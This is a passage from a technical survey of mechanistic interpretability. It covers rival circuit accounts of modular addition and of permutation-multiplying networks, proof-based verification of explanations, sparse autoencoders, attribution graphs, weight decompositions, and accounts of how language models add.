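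The disc is strong evidence against Zhong and colleagues' version of the 2023 account, the Clock, which needs attention to do the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had claimed only that attention and the MLP layer together compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which is still true if the MLP layer does most of the computation. The re-examined Clock network also came from Zhong and colleagues, so nobody has yet shown the disc in the network on which Nanda and colleagues based their claim.

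Defenders of the Clock do not seem to have published a reply, though one in a forum or a peer review would be easy to miss. Later work mostly relies on the undisputed parts of the account. *Assign and Add* (2026) takes it as established that networks learn periodic features for this task, and uses these features to study transformers that first look up the values of variables and then add them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies Nanda and colleagues' analysis to a network that produces its answer as an image, and finds the same trigonometric identities. Neither result requires attention to do the multiplying.

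### How the neurons vote, and why training finds the circles

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claimed a "full mechanistic interpretation" of two-layer networks without attention. Earlier work had described single neurons well, and this paper examined how hundreds of them combine into one answer. Each neuron favours the right answer but also adds unwanted terms that depend on its phase. If the phases at each frequency are spread evenly round the circle, these terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs, a process the paper compares to a majority vote.

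The vote leaves one systematic error. For a network that uses every frequency equally and squares its neurons' inputs instead of cutting off negative ones, the logit of $c$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{n}{2}[c = a+b] + \frac{n}{4}[c = 2a] + \frac{n}{4}[c = 2b]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $n$ and 0 otherwise. With $n = 23$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the right answer 8 scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. These false peaks are another consequence of the factor that depends on $a-b$.

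Squaring makes the algebra easier, but the trained networks used the ordinary cut-off. To justify the substitution, He and colleagues replaced the cut-off in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the square or the absolute value, and fell to about 4 percent with the cube. This agrees with Yip and colleagues' analysis, in which the absolute-value part of the cut-off does the doubling. However, the formula doesn't apply directly to the transformers, because they use only a handful of frequencies.

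He and colleagues also studied how neurons come to specialise. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, a frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. The fastest-growing frequency soon dominates the neuron.

That analysis begins by splitting the weights into frequencies, so it assumes that frequencies are the right units. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* and derived the frequencies from the training data instead. For a fixed $a$, the correct answers are the values of $b$ shifted by $a$. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant), which are waves. When the weights are small, the shifts determine the main term in the training updates, so each frequency grows almost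 independently of the others. A frequency must also grow fast enough to overcome weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

The derivation covers early training in two-layer networks, and a theory of transformers would have to add attention. Attention may matter less to the timing of grokking than people had thought. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that, with suitable training settings for each, transformers took an average of 50,800 steps to go from memorising to generalising, compared with 45,600 for networks without attention. Weight decay had a much larger influence, and too much or too little of it prevented generalisation.

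### Five kinds of revision

These changes differ in how much of the earlier account they reject. A correction replaces a claim that was false of the networks it described. A refinement explains a step that the earlier account did not, and a unification shows that seemingly different accounts are versions of the same one. A change of scope alters what an account covers, such as which networks or which stage of training. A change of unit describes the same network in terms of different parts.

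| Step | Method that made it possible | What it overturned | What it kept | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (2023) | Holding attention constant and comparing gradients and logits | One algorithm for all networks | Circles and multiple frequencies | Change of scope |
| Numerical integration (2024) | Treating neurons as samples from a continuous curve | The Pizza formula as a full account of the logits | Averaging, then doubling the angle | Refinement and correction |
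| Approximate remainder theorem (2025) | Rescaling neurons so that different frequencies can be compared | A separate abstract algorithm for each design | Clock and Pizza as implementations | Unification |
| Shared disc (2025) | Analysing all neurons at one frequency together | Attention as the main multiplier | Circles, frequencies and the Pizza | Change of unit, leading to correction and unification |
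| Majority vote (2026) | Comparing phases across neurons and swapping the cut-off | No earlier claim about the mechanism | The description of single neurons | Refinement |
| Origin in the data (2026) | Deriving training updates from data statistics | The need to assume frequencies in advance | The finished circuit | Change of scope |

One step can combine several kinds of revision, and a change of unit often makes the others possible. When researchers analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime using the waves suited to addition, they found every frequency present and no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses waves suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remain, so the apparent complexity came from the earlier choice of unit. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$,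 which is 5.

The shared disc is the most serious challenge to the Clock, but the claim to have fully reverse-engineered the network was already doubtful, because in 2023 nobody had explained how the MLP layer computes its outputs. The account would have been incomplete even if every later correction were wrong.

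## Rival accounts of networks that multiply permutations, checked by proof

Each new account of modular addition revised an earlier one. For a related task, multiplying permutations, two teams trained the same kind of network and published explanations that contradicted each other. A third team then proposed a new explanation and tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy.

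### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Three objects have six permutations: one leaves everything in place, three swap a pair, and two move all three objects in a cycle. Multiplying permutations means doing one after the other, and $xy$ means "do $y$, then $x$". The order matters. If $x$ swaps 1 and 2 and $y$ swaps 2 and 3, then $xy$ sends 1 to 2, but $yx$ sends 1 to 3.

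The six permutations form a group, called $S_3$, because the product of any two is also one of the six and each can be undone. The group $S_5$ contains the 120 permutations of five objects, so a network that multiplies two of them has 14,400 possible input pairs.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the two permutations in $S_3$ that leave object 3 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Each coset of this subgroup contains the two permutations that send object 3 to the same place or, if we multiply on the other side, the two that send the same object to place 3.

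A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each swap becomes a reflection and each cycle becomes a rotation by a third of a turn, and we can describe each with a 2 × 2 matrix. A representation that doesn't split into smaller ones is irreducible. The simplest useful one, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The frequencies in modular addition also correspond to irreducible representations.

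### Two explanations of the same network

Both teams used a network with one layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$ and sets negative sums to zero. The network then computes a logit for every possible answer $z$.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them, and gives each answer the logit

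$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when $z = xy$. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, it is a theorem that this algorithm works, but only experiments can show that networks use it.

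Chughtai and colleagues had four lines of evidence from a network trained on $S_5$:

- Two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits.
- The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which were those of the same two representations.
- The team could recover the matrices of the product $xy$ from the neurons' activity, almost without error.
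- Removing the standard representation of the product from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing parts that the algorithm doesn't use did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the same architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. They concluded that the neurons work with cosets.

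One of their neurons might test whether $xy$ sends object $j$ to $i$, which happens when $x$ sends to $i$ the same object that $y$ sends $j$ to. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five objects. It takes the number of the object that $x$ sends to $i$ and subtracts the number of the object that $y$ sends $j$ to. If they are the same object, the result is zero and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, $xy$ can't send $j$ to $i$, and the network favours answers that don't either. Another neuron with the signs reversed handles the negative results. Together, 25 such tests, one for each $i$ and $j$, are enough to identify any permutation in $S_5$.

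Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. Most neurons' inputs were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. In 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. The team also altered the networks to test the explanation. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, as expected if the output depends on whether the two numbers cancel. Replacing the cut-off with the absolute value made the loss millions of times smaller, which the representation account gave no reason to expect.

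They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For example, the logits would follow the traces if the network were counting how many cosets two permutations share. They advised researchers to "treat proposed neural mechanisms as theories until they have been thoroughly tested", yet also wrote that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later repeated their interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction.

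### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices of a representation only rearrange them, as a reflection or a 120° rotation rearranges the corners of a triangle. In the weights of a network trained on $S_4$, they found vectors that form a tetrahedron. For $S_5$, the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

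If $B$ is the set of vectors and $a$ is one fixed vector, the logit of $z$ is

$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\max\left(0,\; b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\right)$$

with one neuron, or a group of neurons acting as one, for each pair $b$ and $b'$. We can work this out by hand for an invented $S_3$ circuit. Let $b$ be corner $i$ of the triangle and $b'$ corner $j$. The vector $a$ gives each corner a number, its position along the direction of $a$, and we can choose $a$ so that these numbers are 1, 0 and −1. The neuron then does the same subtraction as a coset neuron. When it is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that sends $j$ to $i$ by the full amount of its activity, and raises every other logit by half that amount, because the cosine of the 120° angle between two corners is −½.

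Suppose both input permutations leave every object in place. Three neurons are active: those for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), each with activity 1, and the one for (1, 3), with activity 2. The correct answer also leaves every object in place, so all three neurons raise its score, by ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. The answer that swaps 1 and 2 sends 2 to 1, so one neuron lowers its score by 1 and the other two raise it by 1½, for a total of ½.

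| Answer | Trace | Logit in the new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place (right) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Either cycle | −1 | −1 |

For any inputs $x$ and $y$, each possible answer can be written as $xgy$, where $g$ is a permutation inserted between them. The answer's logit depends only on $g$, not on $x$ or $y$. The correct answer is $xy$, where $g$ is the identity permutation.

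The example also shows why the traces looked convincing. They explain 80 percent of the variance in these logits, even though the circuit never computes a trace.

Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that each neuron works within one irreducible representation, but they hadn't explained how neurons that only add and apply a cutoff could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues were right that the neurons' inputs are constant on cosets, but they didn't explain how the network sets its output weights, what its bias terms do, or which numbers it uses out of the many choices that would cancel in the right cases. Wu and colleagues proved that input weights with both properties must have the form in the new circuit. The two sets of observations about single neurons were compatible, but both accounts lacked a description of how the neurons work together.

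The new account also explained why networks learn the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than another four-dimensional one, a pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had found but could not explain. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation rearranges has 5 members, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs at least 10 vectors and therefore 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation.

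### How to turn an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps prove something about the network. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier can't assume that anything in the explanation is true.

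Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0 percent, which is a valid but useless ("vacuous") lower bound on accuracy. The other runs every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. A researcher could also run half the inputs and, if the network gets them all right, prove an accuracy of at least 50 percent. A good explanation should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that only the time needed to check the proof counts, not the months researchers may spend studying the network.

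Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Proofs that used all of the explanation needed about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2 percent.

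The bound falls because the verifier has to assume that every part the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Wu and colleagues' verifier for permutation networks has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the new circuit exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network. Because the logits depend only on $g$, running one pair of inputs is enough.
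3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the real network can depart from the idealised one, adding the most that a wrong answer could gain to the most that the right answer could lose.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

In the triangle example, the margin is 1.5. If a wrong answer can gain at most 0.4 and the right answer can lose at most 0.6, the right answer still scores higher. A false explanation would produce an idealised network far from the real one, so the limit in step 3 would be large and the verifier would return a low but valid number.

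### Results for five objects

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Their verifier guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. This threefold saving is modest but should grow with the size of the group, because the verifier's running time increases with the square of the number of permutations instead of the cube.

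They also built a verifier from the coset account, and it returned 0 percent for every network. They could not obtain a useful bound from either earlier account.

The new account's bound was also 0 percent for about half of the networks, even though these networks get essentially every answer right. Wu and colleagues found two faults in them. In some, the vector $a$ differed between neurons, so the number for each object also differed and the logits no longer depended only on $g$. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The team suspected that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral, but did not confirm it.

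Forty-five of the 100 networks had at least one of these two faults. The average bound was 91.7 percent for the other 55 and 50.4 percent for all 100, which implies that the faulty networks' bounds averaged close to zero. About ten of the 55 networks without faults still had bounds below 95 percent.

Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only about half of their networks. Every network they examined had the properties the two earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the gap. The best argument for the method is that failing to prove a bound led them to specific networks that their explanation did not fit.

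*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported parts of the account. It proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and aligns its input and output weights in the way Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on the complete multiplication table. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, it describes each neuron separately, so it doesn't show that the neurons' vectors form a set that the permutations rearrange.

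Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training which part of the input space a network should end up using. For $S_5$ their theory leaves two candidates, both four-dimensional representations. Networks confined to the predicted space from the start generalised after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. The theory allows either candidate, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a reason to expect the standard representation.

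### A poor explanation or a poor proof

A low bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the person who wrote the verifier missed a better argument. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. They say that their coset verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic. Much of the coset account's description of single neurons was true, so its score of 0 makes the account look worse than it was.

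Gross and colleagues' results show that a guarantee can depend heavily on the proof technique. In one of their proofs for the largest-number task, dropping an algebraic trick for bounding sums reduced the guarantee from 70.2 to 34.9 percent, with the same networks and about the same amount of computation. The trick works because some components barely vary, so it draws on knowledge of the network, but a researcher could have that knowledge and not think of the trick.

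Measuring the real error as well as the proven limit can separate the two causes. Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* for sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a language model. For small changes to an input, such as replacing words with synonyms, they proved an upper limit on how far the substitute could differ from the original, and searched for the largest difference they could produce. In GPT-2, both numbers rose in later layers, so weak proofs were not the only reason for the poor guarantees there. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time and only near chosen inputs, so they are much narrower than a bound on accuracy over all inputs. But the same comparison would be easy for $S_5$, where a researcher can measure the difference between the real and idealised networks on all 14,400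 pairs.

An explanation that yields a tight bound can still be incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it can leave out a backup. Suppose a network has two components that each favour the right answer. A verifier whose explanation covers only one of them can still prove perfect accuracy if little computation is needed to show that the other never helps a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues' bounds directly measure whether the explanation is enough to guarantee right answers, although the paper calls them a measure of completeness.

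### Noise and larger networks

The main obstacle to larger proofs is noise, meaning small contributions that follow no known pattern. Suppose 100 components each add an error of 0.01, with random signs. The total error is typically about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for an error of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer transformer. The product of four matrices determines which numbers the network attends to, and a simple approximation to that product was accurate. When the team instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound trivial.

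Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to fine-tune networks so that this noise disappears. That would make proofs easier, but the proofs would apply to the altered network. Some of the noise comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so training can't simply remove it.

The other obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. The procedure approximates each neuron's behaviour using only its strongest feature and bounds the error from ignoring the rest. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. When the crosscoder was trained to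 concentrate each neuron's input in one feature, keeping only the strongest feature preserved 63 percent of the full reconstruction's performance in the layer tested, up from 10 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether these obstacles are permanent. Gross said in 2025 that he had not seen anything that looked like a fundamental barrier. ARC, which funded his work on the largest-number networks, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats compact proofs as a starting point for mathematical explanations that don't have to meet the standard of proof.

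## What changes when the unit of explanation changes

Every test and proof described so far starts from a list of parts. Since 2020, researchers have used neurons, attention heads, learned features and pieces of weight matrices, and some have trained new networks whose parts are easier to interpret. Each choice leaves something different unexplained, and changing the unit can alter conclusions about a network researchers have already mapped.

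### Neurons, heads and learned features

Olah and colleagues described their image circuits mostly in terms of neurons. This is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping patterns of activity to represent more properties than it has neurons. A single neuron would then take part in many circuits. Some neurons are still fairly easy to interpret. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation into simple types, such as neurons that respond when the answer lies in a certain range. Nine percent of the neurons did not fit any type.

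Attention heads are a coarser unit, so the indirect-object circuit can be described with only 26 parts. But a head can have several functions. Copy suppression, the best account of any single head in that circuit, leaves about 23 percent of that head's effect unexplained.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. For a list of activations $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

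where $z$ holds the strength of every feature and $\sigma$ sets nearly all of these strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat h$ is a sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as it can. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label.

An autoencoder never copies a model's activations exactly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that autoencoders trained on GPT-2, with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, captured 89 percent of the variance in the activations. The missing part can matter more than its size suggests. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features stood in for a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only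 as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

Features also make circuits much larger. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier circuits built from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Each node is easier to label than an attention head, but the whole circuit is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once.

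### The same activations, different features

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, which casts doubt on the idea that these features are the network's own parts. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two earlier results that show this. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that changing only the random seed can produce a substantially different set of features. Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that features also vary with the size of the feature list, and argued that they are not canonical units of analysis.

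Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurs across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's autoencoder had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. With more training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at around 8 percent.

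Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings.

The researchers found that the unstable features pointed in different directions in each run but together spanned nearly the same subspace each time. For example, one autoencoder might describe points on a plane by their distances north and east, and another by their distances north-east and north-west. The two would share no direction, but both would cover the whole plane. When the researchers built an artificial dataset in which 20 features shared a plane, the autoencoders recovered those features poorly but reliably found the ones outside it.

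This explanation probably covers only part of the instability. In GPT-2, the unstable features still spread over roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for stable ones, so their subspace is not especially small. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In an older design, 81 percent of the features were stable, but the autoencoder captured only 83 percent of the variance. A researcher can therefore make features more reproducible by leaving more of the activations unexplained. A good label does not guarantee that a feature is real or identifiable. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced features that scored well on automatic tests of interpretability, but very few of these features recurred.

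### Graphs of a replacement model

An ordinary autoencoder describes activations but not how the network computed them. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), built a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. The transcoder is a set of sparse features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They developed the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

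Barez and colleagues report that a full replacement model's most probable next word matches the original model's on only about half of prompts. The method also freezes attention by copying from the original model how much each head draws on each earlier position. A graph therefore shows what information a head moved, but not why it drew on those positions.

Attribution graphs have almost the reverse of the gap in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads and left the MLP layers running, whereas an attribution graph maps the MLPs and treats attention patterns as fixed. In the older circuit's central step, S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, which steers them away from "John". A graph with frozen attention would miss this step. Researchers at Anthropic later traced attention scores back to features too. Gao and colleagues say that this usually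 doesn't give simple circuits, because the computation is spread across heads.

Attribution graphs also narrowed the typical map from one behaviour across many prompts to one answer to one prompt. Gao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the connections between features, which are hard to interpret until a specific prompt shows which ones are active.

### Components of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders compute in a different way from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to relate a graph to the weights. They divide up the weights themselves. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

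$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations ($V_c$) and writes one direction ($U_c$). A second network learns to predict which pieces are necessary on each input. Training then switches off the other pieces, wholly or partly and in many combinations, and penalises any change in the output. Some combinations are random, and a search picks others to change the output as much as possible.

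This requirement addresses a weakness in the usual completeness test, which can miss two omitted heads whose effects cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues would count both heads as necessary, because their test must also hold when only one of them is missing.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which 205 on average were necessary at each position in the text. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model performed like one trained with 8 to 12 percent of the original compute. This is similar to the GPT-4 figure, but it covers all the attention and MLP weights of a far smaller model, so the comparison is rough. The pieces were also fragile under a determined search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 when the search ran for 20 steps to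 25.3 when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that the supposedly unnecessary pieces can still severely disrupt the output.

A transcoder given a longer list of features uses nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into narrow ones. But in an encouraging result, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than the one above.

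The new unit also changed the explanation of a familiar behaviour. Many language models have a "previous token head", which attends mostly to the word just before, and this model had one in its second layer. In the decomposition, the behaviour instead appeared to depend on a pair of pieces with substantial weight in several heads. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, which no other removal of its kind did. If that is right, the head is a prominent part of the mechanism but not all of it.

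The older explanation in terms of heads held up better in GPT-2 small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides that model's weights into 442,368 components and identifies some that underlie the known groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit. Deleting one pair of components from the weights substantially weakened the attention pattern of the S-inhibition heads. The decomposition adds detail to the circuit but leaves it incomplete, because some mechanisms remained mixed together.

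### Networks trained to be legible

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero. A neuron in such a network has only a few connections, so it can't easily take part in many computations.

The tests covered 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model with similar overall performance. The quotation circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

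Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, and long lists caused the same error in similarly capable dense models. This prediction is a good test of the explanation because nobody had used those inputs to find the circuit.

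Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, and even their circuits are only partly isolated. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit accounts for 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a single weight as the unit of explanation, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually in sparse models but not in dense ones.

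These results don't directly revise an earlier circuit map, because the sparse model is a different network. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These experiments show that the two models hold similar information, but they don't yet show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

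### Three accounts of how language models add

Addition in language models is an example of how much the choice of unit can affect an explanation. Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond to answers between 150 and 180, and another to an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that match its pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because many neurons raise it.

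Nikankin and colleagues' circuit, made of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, recovered 96 percent of performance on a normalised score. In a separate test, the score was still high when they kept only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers. When they removed the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, more than on other problems. When the model answered wrongly, the neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. A shortage of relevant heuristics did not explain the mistakes, since those problems had more of them on average.

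Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way a model represents whole numbers. They found that a number $a$ sits on a generalised helix, made of a straight line and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \ldots\right]^\top, \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

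where $C$ is a fitted matrix. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers read off the answer. Replacing the inputs of the important neurons with values fitted to this account preserved about 75 percent of their performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't establish that it is. The Pizza algorithm for modular addition also ends up with the summed angle, and they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate how GPT-J builds the helix for $a+b$. They also say the helix may be one of several methods, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had less influence on the answer.

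The third account comes from attribution graphs. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news item, reports that Anthropic researchers found parallel paths for mental arithmetic in Claude. In Lindsey and colleagues' (2025) example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models alone can't explain why the first two accounts differ. The accounts may well describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron receives a wave that peaks at a sum of 95, and the neuron cuts off the wave's negative half. How the neuron looks depends on the wave's period.

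| Period | Sums from 0 to 198 that activate the neuron | As a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Odd sums | The answer is odd |
| 10 | Sums ending in 3 to 7 | The last digit is close to 5 |
| 100 | 0–19, 71–119 and 171–198 | The answer is in one of these ranges |

These neurons are invented, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did fit waves to neurons' inputs, before the cut-off, while Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons' outputs, after it. The parallel paths are consistent with the same account, because short periods determine the last digit, while the longest period and the straight line give the approximate size.

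A real disagreement remains about organisation. If later neurons all depend on a shared helix for $a+b$ as an intermediate result, "bag" describes them poorly. Moving that helix to the position for a different sum should then change their activity together, in a predictable way. Nikankin and colleagues call the wave-based account only a partial view, partly because it leaves out many features and the other arithmetic operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own tests give this criticism some support, since on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix carried less of the relevant information than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

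Other work has proposed new accounts of addition more often than it has reconciled existing ones. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also explains addition with waves, but assigns the answer's approximate size to the MLPs and properties such as odd or even mainly to attention. In GPT-J, by contrast, the MLPs do most of the computation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) proposes that a Llama model adds in several stages. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons that produce each digit of the answer independently, and notes that nobody has established a unified account. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still treated heuristics and a single algorithm as alternatives, and examined whether the same neurons handle sums written as symbols, word problems and code. No study seems to have tested all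 three accounts on the same model.

### The unit as a hypothesis

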